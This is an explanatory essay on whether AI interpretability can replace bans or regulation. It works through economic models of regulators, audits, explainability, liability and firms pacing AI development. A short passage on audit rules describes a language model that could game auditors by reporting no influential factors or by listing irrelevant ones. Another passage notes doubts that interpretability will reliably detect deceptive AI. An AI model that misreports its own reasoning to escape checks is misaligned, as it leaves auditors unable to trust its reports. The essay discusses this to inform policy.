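# Banning AI, regulating it, or making it understandable: three strategies against AI harm

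## The three strategies and the argument that transparency can replace rules

Governments, companies and researchers have three broad ways of limiting harm from artificial intelligence (AI). They can forbid certain systems or uses. They can allow systems on conditions, such as testing, human oversight or liability for damage. Or they can make the systems easier to understand, so that people can see how a model reaches its outputs and check its properties. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide for policymakers.

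One argument is that AI systems need less regulation when people can understand how they work. If so, funding research into transparency would make some rules unnecessary. But a legislature that waits for this research would leave people exposed to harm in the meantime if the argument is wrong.

A bank that uses a model to decide loans shows how the strategies differ. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025), an economics paper on the timing of AI rules, uses the same case. The bank trains its model on records of past borrowers, including their incomes, debts, payment histories and perhaps purchases. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match who repaid and who did not. The bank then uses the model to score new applicants and lends to those who score well. The bank wants profit, but the public may also want equal treatment of different groups and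 banks that survive a recession. If the model is a large neural network, it is a black box, meaning that the bank's staff can see the application and the score but cannot follow the reasons in between.

### Forbidding the model

Prohibition means a legal ban on building, selling or using a kind of AI system, or on one use of it. These bans differ greatly in reach. A ban on a use would bar a bank's credit model from lending decisions but leave it legal for, say, sorting the bank's mail. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, bans emotion recognition in this way in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons. A ban on a product would take the credit model off the market. A ban on developing a capability would stop anyone from training such a model, and proposals to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) are of this kind.

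The campaign group PauseAI prefers bans that apply at an early stage. Its *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* ranks measures by whether they act on usage, deployment, training runs, or hardware and algorithms. PauseAI reasons that a rule on usage depends on potentially millions of users obeying it, while a rule on training depends only on developers. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that earlier controls are less targeted. Export controls on advanced chips constrain medical research and climate modelling as much as they constrain weapons development, because a chip has no fixed purpose.

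Authorities need comparatively little technical knowledge to impose a ban. They need a workable definition of what is banned, a way to catch violators, and agreement that the harm outweighs the benefit, which can be hard to get. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare two possible laws on police use of facial recognition. A ban requires lawmakers to agree that the technology does more harm than good, while a duty to disclose its use requires them to agree only that the public should know. When a ban is a mistake, people lose whatever the system would have done better than its replacement. In lending, the replacement is a human loan officer, who is slower and has biases too.

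### Allowing it on conditions

Regulation of deployed systems lets the bank use its model, subject to certain requirements. Gillis and colleagues sort these requirements by the stage at which they apply. Before training, a regulator can forbid the bank to use ethnicity as an input. Between training and use, the regulator can test the model in a simulated recession and refuse permission if too many risky borrowers get loans. After deployment, the regulator can compare approval rates across groups and penalise the bank for a gap.

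A rule can govern one stage and be checked at another. A regulator short of staff might inspect a bank's files for violations of an input rule only after lending figures show a racial disparity. Gillis and colleagues see particular promise in the stage between training and use, which human decision-making often lacks. A loan officer's policy is seldom written down in full before the officer starts making decisions, whereas a trained model is a mathematical object that others can test in advance. Rules on outcomes can penalize lenders for bad luck, because defaults rise in a recession even under a sensible lending policy.

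Regulating AI takes more knowledge than banning it. Guha and colleagues point out that regulators who write detailed instructions must know enough to set specific, practical standards. Disclosure duties require less knowledge, because an agency can ask for everything "relevant" or "material". But somebody still has to know what to ask for, and catching false or missing statements takes auditors or whistleblowers. Excessive requirements burden developers first and then their customers. By contrast, Curl and Rozenshtein observe that when a system of after-the-fact remedies lets harm through, the victims bear it first and must then seek compensation through courts that may be slow and expensive. They add that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none, since it creates an illusion of oversight.

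### Making it readable

The third strategy is to raise interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. As public policy, this means funding the research, which is also called interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues for government support, partly on the ground that leaders and operators will not adopt systems they find unpredictable. The field includes several quite different techniques, which would give the bank different things.

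An interpretable model is simple enough to read directly. The bank could replace its network with a scorecard that subtracts points for late payments and high debts. The scorecard may not be any less accurate. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reports that models small enough to fit on an index card are as accurate as deep learning on one well-known set of loan data.

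A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box in place and uses a second method to produce a simplified account of its output, for instance that an applicant's debts counted most. This account may misdescribe the network, and *Transparent AI* (2025) warns that such explanations can create misplaced confidence in opaque systems.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal computations behind a network's behaviour. In the bank's network, they might find a component that tracks ethnicity even though ethnicity was not an input. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers such targeted work feasible for safety-critical mechanisms. But it considers a full understanding of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, far beyond current capabilities.

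Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. The bank might try to prove that a rise in income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers an applicant's score. Such a proof can hold even if nobody understands how the network computes the score. It does not show that the specification captures what people mean by fair lending.

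Authorities that rely on transparency must know what counts as an adequate explanation, but Guha and colleagues find little consensus on how to measure interpretability. Requiring readable models may sacrifice useful complexity. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) shows that restricting firms to fully transparent models is inefficient when the gap between the firm's interests and the regulator's is small relative to the uncertainty about the world. But if an authority accepts more complex models and trusts a faulty explanation of one, it can approve a harmful model.

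### Four steps from seeing to safety

Suppose the bank's network marks down people who shop at certain stores, and that those stores serve mostly one ethnic group. Nobody at the bank intended this or knows about it. The substitution argument, the claim that transparency reduces the need for regulation, then runs as follows:

1. The harm comes from something inside the system that nobody saw.
2. A method reveals it reliably.
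3. The finding reaches someone able to correct or stop the system.
4. That person has reason to act.

Each step can fail on its own. The harm may have no hidden cause, because the bank may already know that its model charges desperate borrowers more and want it to do so. Researchers would then have nothing to uncover.

Reliable detection is difficult because assuring people that a model is safe requires showing that it has no harmful components. Finding one discriminatory component does not show that there are no others, which would require searching the whole model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that credibly showing the absence of dangerous mechanisms remains a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose internals are public. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a forum post whose author once held the opposite view, argues that interpretability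 research is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

Understanding a system doesn't ensure that outsiders learn about it. An analyst at the bank could discover the shopping pattern and record it only in an internal memo. Even publication may not help a rejected applicant much. Guha and colleagues describe why sceptics doubt that disclosure would succeed for AI as it has in securities markets, where shareholders can bring valuable lawsuits, analysts turn technical filings into signals that ordinary buyers understand, and buyers can take their money elsewhere. A person who has been refused a mortgage has few of these advantages.

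The argument that transparency can replace rules depends most on rules to supply the motive to act. If the shopping data help predict repayment, the bank loses money by removing them. Bad publicity or competition might change its mind. Otherwise, the usual reasons to remove the data are a fine, a lawsuit or an order from a supervisor, all of which come from law.

The argument needs all four steps, so someone can find each one plausible and still doubt the conclusion. For illustration, if each step had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

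### Who defends the argument

The argument has a strong version, that transparent systems need no rules, and a weak version, that they need fewer or lighter ones. Nobody serious appears to have defended the strong version in print.

The nearest argument to this in welfare economics is in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020). The paper concludes that the best regulation of firms that may discriminate requires disclosure and otherwise leaves training unrestricted. Applied to the bank, the reasoning is that a regulator who cannot see the data does not know whether shopping habits predict repayment or serve to screen out a minority. The regulator may therefore have to ban the variable and lose any useful information it carries. An audit of the training data and procedure shows why the variable is used, so the regulator can allow every variable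 that really predicts repayment. Disclosing only the finished decision rule changes nothing fundamental in the paper's model, because the regulator still cannot tell why a variable is there.

This argument supports the weak version well but not the strong one, because the disclosure is compulsory and the regulator still acts against variables that predict nothing. The law provides both the means of reporting the finding and the reason to respond to it. The model also assumes that firms cannot manipulate what the audit reveals.

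Others argue for the weak version less formally. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) wants regulation to begin with mandatory disclosure of the measurements and controls that AI companies already use. He thinks this is wiser than trying to prevent every imagined harm. He compares it to accounting, which has a standards body, enforcement agencies and auditors, so his proposal is lighter on substantive rules than on institutions to set and enforce them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also asks for disclosure in *The Urgency of Interpretability* and thinks it is too early to mandate inspections of models' internals.

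Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) explicitly reject the strong version of this argument in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how developers could back up their claims with evidence. They state that the ability to verify claims would not be enough by itself. They note that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards organisations still have to bring developers' incentives into line with the public interest.

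### Understanding first, or a law that demands it

Others hold that understanding must come before rules. Prateek Tripathi's *The AI "black box" conundrum* (2024), written for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that regulation cannot be effective unless the systems it governs are fully understood. Tripathi too uses the example of a refused loan, in which an applicant who cannot learn the reason for the refusal cannot fix the problem.

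This is too strong as a general principle. Lending law has long applied to human loan officers, whose reasoning inspectors cannot observe directly, and a regulator can compare approval rates across groups without examining the model's internal workings. Tripathi also remarks that people understood how the internet worked but could not predict how society would use it. This counts against the substitution argument too, because the internet was hard to regulate even though its engineers understood it.

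In *When Code Isn't Law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) start from a similar premise, that nobody can directly audit deep-learning systems for compliance with regulations, but conclude that more regulation is needed. They propose containing the risks of today's opaque models through licensing, compulsory disclosure and powers of rapid intervention, while supporting research into designs that can be proved safe.

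A mixed view is that the law should require interpretability. Rudin would bar black boxes from decisions such as home loans unless no equally accurate interpretable model exists, and *Transparent AI* recommends that regulators treat inherently interpretable models as the preferred approach. Existing law partly does this. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, though *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) notes that the accompanying guidance acknowledges the required level is unclear. The same paper describes a more exact requirement from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which in 2023 rejected generic reasons for credit denials and said a lender that relied on spending behaviour had to name the specific behaviour.

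On this view, transparency and rules complement each other, and better tools may make more ambitious rules possible. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) imagines courts checking whether a government agency had properly analysed its AI system's reasoning, much as they now check how agencies use scientific evidence. An inspector with a reliable way to find the bank's shopping pattern could enforce a ban on using such patterns, whereas the same ban would have no effect today.

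### What evidence could settle it

Recorded cases of harm can show whether a hidden cause was at work (step 1). If the people in charge usually knew about the fault, or could have seen it in the outputs, better tools for looking inside the AI would have added little. Mathematical proofs and experiments on AI models can show whether hidden causes can be detected reliably (step 2). A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down, and an experiment in which researchers plant a fault and then search for it may make the method look more reliable than it is.

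Experiments on people who receive explanations and the record of what AI companies disclose both bear on whether a finding reaches someone able to use it (step 3). The experiments are relevant because a warning has not really reached a reader who misunderstands it. Evidence on the motive to act (step 4) comes from economic models of what a self-interested firm would do under stated assumptions, and from the history of bans and rules. In that history, most of the firms that responded to a disclosed fault were already subject to some law, so it is difficult to say how they would have behaved with transparency alone.

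## Economic models of a regulator facing an opaque algorithm

Economists have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who knows more and wants something different. In AI regulation, the principal is the regulator and the agent is a firm, such as a bank, that builds and uses an algorithm. The regulator sets the rules, knowing that the firm will do whatever suits it best within them.

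The assumptions of these models matter as much as their results. The models are relevant to the last two steps of the substitution argument, which concern whether a finding reaches someone able to use it and whether that person has reason to act.

### Simple models, or complex models with a summary

Blattner and colleagues imagine a lender whose algorithm takes an applicant's credit file and returns a predicted chance of repayment. The lender wants the most accurate predictions possible. The regulator wants accuracy too, but has another goal, such as similar scores for different ethnic groups or reliable predictions in a recession. The algorithm has too many parameters for the regulator to take in, so the regulator can choose between two policies.

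One policy is to allow only simple models, meaning weighted sums of a few variables. The regulator can read such a model completely and dictate every weight, which removes any conflict with the lender. However, the model ignores most of the credit file.

The other policy lets the lender use any algorithm whose simplified explanation passes a check. This explanation is the weighted sum of a few variables, chosen by the regulator, that comes closest to the lender's scores. The regulator requires the weights to have particular values.

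Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender will then follow the regulator's wishes on everything the explanation covers and its own wishes on the rest. In their example, the algorithm uses two facts about each applicant, whether the person has defaulted before and whether they have a line of credit secured on a house. The credit line is a good sign in normal times but a bad sign in a recession. A regulator worried about recessions wants the algorithm to count it against the applicant, while the lender wants to use its average effect. If the explanation covers only past defaults, the regulator controls how the algorithm treats them, but the lender still treats the credit line as before.

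Which policy is better for the regulator depends on a comparison of two errors. Let f(x) be the score that the lender would like to give an applicant with credit file x, and g(x) the score that the regulator would like. Allowing complex models with an explanation is better when

min E[(f(x) − g(x) − x₁β)²] < min E[(g(x) − x₂β)²].

E is the average over applicants, x₁ stands for the variables in the explanation, x₂ for the variables in the simple model, and β for the weights that minimize each side. The left side measures the disagreement between lender and regulator that the explanation does not capture. The right side measures how far the best simple model is from what the regulator wants.

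Full transparency is therefore best when the two parties disagree greatly and in complicated ways, or when a simple model would be nearly ideal. Rudin's result on loan data suggests that simple models sometimes are nearly ideal, though experiments are needed to show how often they lose accuracy.

Simplicity sometimes creates a conflict. Suppose a company sells a diagnostic algorithm to a hospital whose patients differ from the company's own sample. Both agree on how symptoms relate to the disease, so they have no conflict over a flexible algorithm, which can give the right answer for every patient. A simple algorithm will make mistakes about some patients, and the company would prefer the version that makes the fewest mistakes on its own sample, even if another version would make fewer on the hospital's patients.

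The regulator also has to decide which variables the explanation should cover. Many existing tools select the variables that best summarise an algorithm's overall behaviour. Blattner and colleagues show that a regulator does better with variables that predict where it and the lender disagree. If the regulator is worried about ethnic disparity, these are the variables that best predict ethnicity, even if they are poor predictors of repayment.

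### A trial on credit records

To see how much this matters, Blattner and colleagues took the files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. Each file had 518 variables, such as debts, missed payments and credit limits. The researchers trained algorithms on 80% of the files to predict whether a person would default within two years, and kept the rest for testing.

The complex algorithm combined many decision trees, while the simple one was a weighted sum of five variables. Each explanation also used five variables. Blattner and colleagues assumed the lender would approve everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%, and compared approval rates for minority and other applicants. The files did not record ethnicity, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.

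| What the lender may use | Approval gap, in percentage points | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Any algorithm, checked with a general-purpose explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Any algorithm, checked with an explanation aimed at the disparity | about 0 | 0.1031 |
| A simple model with weights chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| A simple model with weights chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

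The complex algorithm with a targeted explanation had a smaller gap and a smaller error than either simple model. Blattner and colleagues write in their introduction that the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, but their detailed results show that a gap of 1.0 or 1.8 points remained.

The general-purpose explanation relied on signs of past trouble, such as the share of accounts on which the person had ever been late, while the targeted one included signs of access to credit, such as the average limit on the person's cards. In a second trial, where the regulator cared about predictions in a recession, both explanations again did better for the regulator than a simple model. The choice between them mattered little, because the same kinds of variables predicted default in good and bad times.

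Most of the lost accuracy came from discarding 513 variables, since a weighted sum of all 518 had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the complex algorithm. A better-designed readable model might lose less. The trial was also a simulation, in which no real lender was trying to get around the constraint and the regulator knew as much as the lender about how each variable relates to repayment. A regulator who knew less would sometimes demand the wrong weights.

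The gap shrinks in this model because the regulator can forbid algorithms whose explanations fail the test. The lender cares only about accuracy, so if the regulator merely published the explanation, the lender would keep its preferred algorithm and the gap would stay at 4.5 points. With a good explanation, the regulator can use a less restrictive rule, because it no longer has to ban complex algorithms to get fair results. As in the model by Rambachan and colleagues, this supports only the weak version of the substitution argument, because the lighter rule still has to be compulsory.

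### Why a firm would look for faults in its own algorithm

The lender in that model knows what its algorithm does and approves of it, but in other cases the firm does not know. Pricing algorithms, for example, may learn to keep prices high together without anyone telling them to. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) models a firm whose algorithm may engage in such misconduct by itself. The firm can make the algorithm easier to understand, which helps its staff find and fix the problem, or it can make the algorithm harder to understand. A regulator occasionally audits the firm and fines it for any misconduct found.

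The firm chooses x and p to minimise its expected cost:

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) m η(x) F

- x is explainability, from 0 to 1, meaning how easily people can identify misconduct by the algorithm.
- p is the compliance level, meaning the probability that there is no misconduct.
- C(x) is the cost of changing explainability from the level the technology has to begin with. It includes lost accuracy and engineers' time.
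- Ψ(x, p) is the cost of reaching compliance level p, for instance through internal audits. Each further improvement in p costs more than the last, and explainability makes every improvement cheaper.
- m is the probability that the regulator audits the firm.
- η(x) is the probability that an audit detects misconduct when there is some.
- F is the fine.

The last term is the expected fine. The firm pays F only if there is misconduct, the regulator audits, and the audit succeeds, so the three probabilities multiply.

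To find the firm's best compliance level, differentiate the total cost with respect to p and set the result to zero. C(x) does not contain p, so it drops out. The second term gives Ψp, the cost of a small further improvement in compliance. The third gives −mη(x)F, the resulting saving in expected fines. The condition is therefore

Ψp = m η(x) F.

The firm keeps improving its algorithm until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in fines.

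An example with invented numbers shows how explainability and audits interact. Suppose the cost of compliance is Ψ = 50(1 − x/2)p², so that full explainability halves it. The regulator audits one firm in five (m = 0.2), detects half of all misconduct (η = 0.5) and imposes a fine of 100. The right side of the condition is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, and the left side is 100(1 − x/2)p. Compliance, p, is 0.1 with an opaque algorithm (x = 0) and doubles to 0.2 with a fully explainable one (x = 1).

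If the regulator stops auditing, m is zero and so is the right side. The firm then chooses p = 0 whether its algorithm is opaque or explainable, because a lower cost of compliance gives it no reason to comply. If the regulator instead doubles the audit rate to 0.4, p is 0.2 for the opaque algorithm and 0.4 for the explainable one. Full explainability thus raises p by 0.1 at an audit rate of 0.2 and by 0.2 at a rate of 0.4. In this example, explainability achieves more when the regulator audits more, contrary to the substitution argument.

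This conclusion depends on the firm gaining nothing from compliance except lower fines. Lambin and Raizonville note that Ψ can also include private gains and losses. Suppose customers dislike the misconduct, so that eliminating misconduct that would otherwise be certain is worth 5 to the firm. The condition becomes Ψp = mη(x)F + 5. Without any audits, p is 0.05 for the opaque algorithm and 0.1 for the explainable one, so transparency does some good even without a regulator. But if the misconduct earns the firm 15, the right side is negative even at the original audit rate, and the firm does nothing to prevent it.

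Whether transparency can replace rules depends largely on whether the firm would benefit from fixing the fault. A bank gains from fixing an error that makes it refuse good borrowers, but loses from fixing a feature that lets it overcharge desperate ones. Even firms that see a risk to themselves may not act on it. In a McKinsey survey of 2,360 companies that Lambin and Raizonville cite, 39% of respondents recognised a risk from poor explainability, but only 21% said they were actively addressing it.

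### When audits encourage hiding

Explainability can also help the regulator, because an inspector may find misconduct more easily in an algorithm that people can follow. In that case, η rises with x, and the firm has a reason to keep its algorithm opaque.

Suppose the invented numbers stay the same, with one firm in five audited, but audits detect 50% of misconduct in an explainable algorithm and only 30% in an opaque one. With the explainable algorithm, the firm chooses p = 0.2, spends 1 on compliance and expects to pay 8 in fines, for a total of 9. With the opaque algorithm, it chooses p = 0.06, spends 0.18 and expects to pay 5.64, for a total of 5.82. The firm saves 3.18 by using the opaque algorithm. If audits detected 50% of misconduct in both, the opaque algorithm would instead cost it an extra 0.5.

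In general, Lambin and Raizonville find that a firm makes its algorithm more explainable only if

(1 − p) × (η′/η) × (Ψp / −Ψx) < 1,

where η′ is the rate at which explainability improves audits and −Ψx is the rate at which it cuts the cost of compliance. Firms are more likely to hide how their algorithms work when explainability helps inspectors a lot, when it helps the firm's own staff little, and when compliance is expensive. Compliance is expensive in this sense when misconduct is profitable, so the firms with most to hide have the strongest reason to hide it. In the extreme case where inspectors cannot detect anything in the original technology, firms invest in neither explainability nor compliance.

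Lambin and Raizonville conclude that regulators in this position should consider either not auditing at all or setting a minimum standard of explainability. Ending audits would remove the reason to hide, but in the invented example it would also reduce compliance from 6% to zero. Requiring the explainable algorithm and keeping the audits would raise compliance to 20%. A minimum standard is difficult to set, however, because it needs an agreed measure of explainability.

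Forcing firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are could help or hurt. A regulator might audit firms with explainable algorithms less often, reasonably assuming that they comply more. Firms would then make their algorithms more explainable to avoid audits. But a regulator eager for results might audit those firms more often, because it is more likely to catch violations there. Lambin and Raizonville call this regulatory opportunism. It can reduce both explainability and compliance when fines are small and explainability helps inspectors much more than it helps firms. They suggest that legislators could prevent it by changing the regulator's objectives. They also note that firms would have a much stronger incentive to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence.

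A similar problem arises when an AI system reports the reasons for its own decisions. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a language model that scores job applicants and reports how much each factor counted. If auditors mostly check the factors with the highest reported importance, the model earns the best score by reporting that no factor counted, since such a report attracts no checks. Rewarding the model for every factor it reports instead lets it gain by listing factors that had no influence.

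Audits need not depend so heavily on explainability. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that firms can cite trade secrecy, or the risk that people will game a published algorithm, to hide self-serving decisions. They propose examining what kinds of errors an algorithm makes and how its decisions differ across groups, which an inspector can do even if nobody understands how the algorithm works. In Lambin and Raizonville's terms, such tests would make η depend less on x. A firm would then gain less by hiding its algorithm and have more reason to make it understandable for its own use.

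### When customers want explanations

The explanations so far have gone to a regulator or the firm's own staff, but laws can also require firms to explain decisions to customers. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms that sell an AI-based product such as loans. Customers differ in how much they care about quality and in which kind of explanation suits them. A policymaker decides how complete the explanations must be, from no explanation to a full one, and the firms then choose quality and price.

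Full explanations can leave everyone worse off, regardless of what they cost to provide. When the firms use different methods and explain only part of each decision, some customers find one firm's explanations more useful and others prefer its rival's, so each firm can charge the customers who prefer its explanations a little more. As explanations become complete, every customer finds both firms' explanations satisfactory, and the firms have to compete on price. Under some conditions, they make losses and leave the market. Customers would have gained from the lower prices, but they lose because the product is no longer on sale.

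In the same model, requiring some explanation generally makes society better off than letting firms choose whether to explain, although the best requirement may be a partial one. US credit law, which requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, is closer to a partial requirement than a complete one.

The model also gives some support to leaving firms unregulated. When customers choose mainly by explanation and the two firms use different methods, unregulated firms settle on an explanation level of 1 − 1/(36βt), where β measures the cost of quality and t measures how much customers dislike an explanation that does not suit them. If βt is 1, firms provide about 97% of a full explanation. In a simplified version where firms have little freedom over price and quality, an unregulated market can produce higher welfare than a regulated one.

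These results depend on the strong assumptions that explanations are free, do not reduce accuracy and do not help anyone copy or game the algorithm, and that every customer buys from one of two firms. The most important assumption is that customers like having explanations for their own sake, and nobody uses one to discover discrimination or correct an error. The model can therefore show how a disclosure rule could disrupt a market, but not whether explanations help people prevent harm.

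### When safety is profitable

The best economic case for markets is that unsafe products are bad for business. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms. A typical customer is a travel agency that uses a chatbot to deal with the public. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined.

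The model has four stages. First, the provider decides how much to spend on making its AI model safe. It then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Next, each agency may pay for additional safety training with its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. More total safety training makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns.

In one simple version of the formula, an agency wants √(bA/λ) units of safety training, where b measures how much the agency could save by preventing accidents, A is the effect of the agency's costs on its profits, and λ is the price of safety training. If accidents become four times as costly, the agency wants twice as much training. If accidents cost it enough, the agency invests in training even without a safety standard.

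Competition gives agencies another reason to invest in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. But competition also reduces profits, and an agency with lower profits gains less from each improvement, so total investment can fall as competition increases.

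The provider is more likely to invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment if it is stricter than what firms would do anyway, and otherwise has no effect. A very strict standard could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid that problem but cost public money. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which Tsoy discusses, a weak standard can reduce investment in safety.

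If the law only shifts part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover its share and nobody's investment changes. Adding new liability can increase investment if safety training can prevent most of the accidents in question. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly reduces everyone's profits, which weakens their incentive to invest.

The substitution argument is strongest in Tsoy's model. If interpretability research made faults cheaper to find and fix, λ would fall and firms would make their products safer without any new rule. Compliance would then be profitable for the firm itself, a possibility that Lambin and Raizonville's model allows for but does not assume.

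How far this reasoning extends depends on b, the cost of accidents to the firm. A traveller who receives bad advice will probably find out and complain, but a person refused a loan because of a hidden pattern in shopping data will probably never know why, so the bank's reputation will not suffer. b may also include fines, in which case some of what counts as market incentive in the model comes from law.

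Rules can also help markets work by letting buyers judge what they are getting. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study firms that adapt a provider's AI model. In their economic model, policies that strengthen competition on quality, such as action against false claims about AI products, always benefit consumers. Policies that strengthen competition on price help only when computing or data preparation is expensive, because lower prices give firms less reason to improve their products. The economic model covers product quality in general, not safety or opacity.

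Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce safety standards perfectly and that no firm can drive its competitors out of business by adopting AI. The model covers errors that are frequent enough for training data to reduce them at a predictable rate, but not catastrophic risks.

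## Models of halting, slowing and safety research when the risk is catastrophe

Fines, lawsuits and lost customers come after the harm. They are less useful against irreversible harm, because the first failure may be the only one. Economists who study such harm ask how quickly people should adopt or develop a technology while still learning how dangerous it is.

### Waiting for evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of language models even after learning that the models harm students. The more capable the technology is, the more damage its misuse does.

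Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

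- Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates.
- α measures how well the new technology suits the sector.
- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so.
- η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.
- δ is the damage in the sector, as a multiple of the new technology's quality.
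- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the yearly risk of being trapped by a disaster, multiplied by what the sector would then lose, which is the old technology's output plus the net damage from the new one.

In the example, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors cannot switch back. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the formula implies that about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years and about 78% after 40. If it improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40.

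If a technology could do damage greater than its output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The potential damage grows faster too, and more of the benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

### When a ban in some sectors makes sense

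Firms switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a tax in each sector equal to the expected damage to others, but it would need detailed knowledge of every sector. A single tax rate for all sectors delays adoption without changing which sectors adopt first, and those may be the wrong ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

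A government can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology by barring it from the most dangerous ones until a disaster has become unlikely enough. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that if firms don't bear the full damage, some such temporary ban is better than no regulation. The government still has to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous. Combining the ban with a general tax works better than either alone.

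The right length for the ban depends on μ, so research that gave good evidence of safety would allow the government to lift it sooner. This supports the weak version of the substitution argument, that transparency permits lighter rules, but the ban stays in place until the evidence arrives. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger over time even if no one uses the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, a ban delays the evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors might then be worthwhile.

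*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) instead finds that liability after harm occurs outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios, although the best approach depends on how large the harm is relative to the benefits. Liability is weakest for catastrophic harms, because it needs a working court and a defendant who can pay.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

A firm that wants to slow down may worry that its rival will not. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when competing firms would still choose pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea.

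Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as that firm moves further above the threshold.

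A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would cause the same loss as it actually does.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold.
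- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and threshold. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms do better by racing, even if they could agree to slow down. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, each firm races if it expects the other to race, although both would be better off pacing.

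In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety progress speeds up to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The effective hazard may fall too, because racing firms stay closer to the threshold, but never by a larger proportion than the cutoffs. Faster safety research therefore favours pacing but does not guarantee it. Firms that start too far above the threshold keep racing even under the pacing strategy, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

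The firms in this model care only about their own profits and cannot invest in safety themselves. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would have more reason to slow down.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

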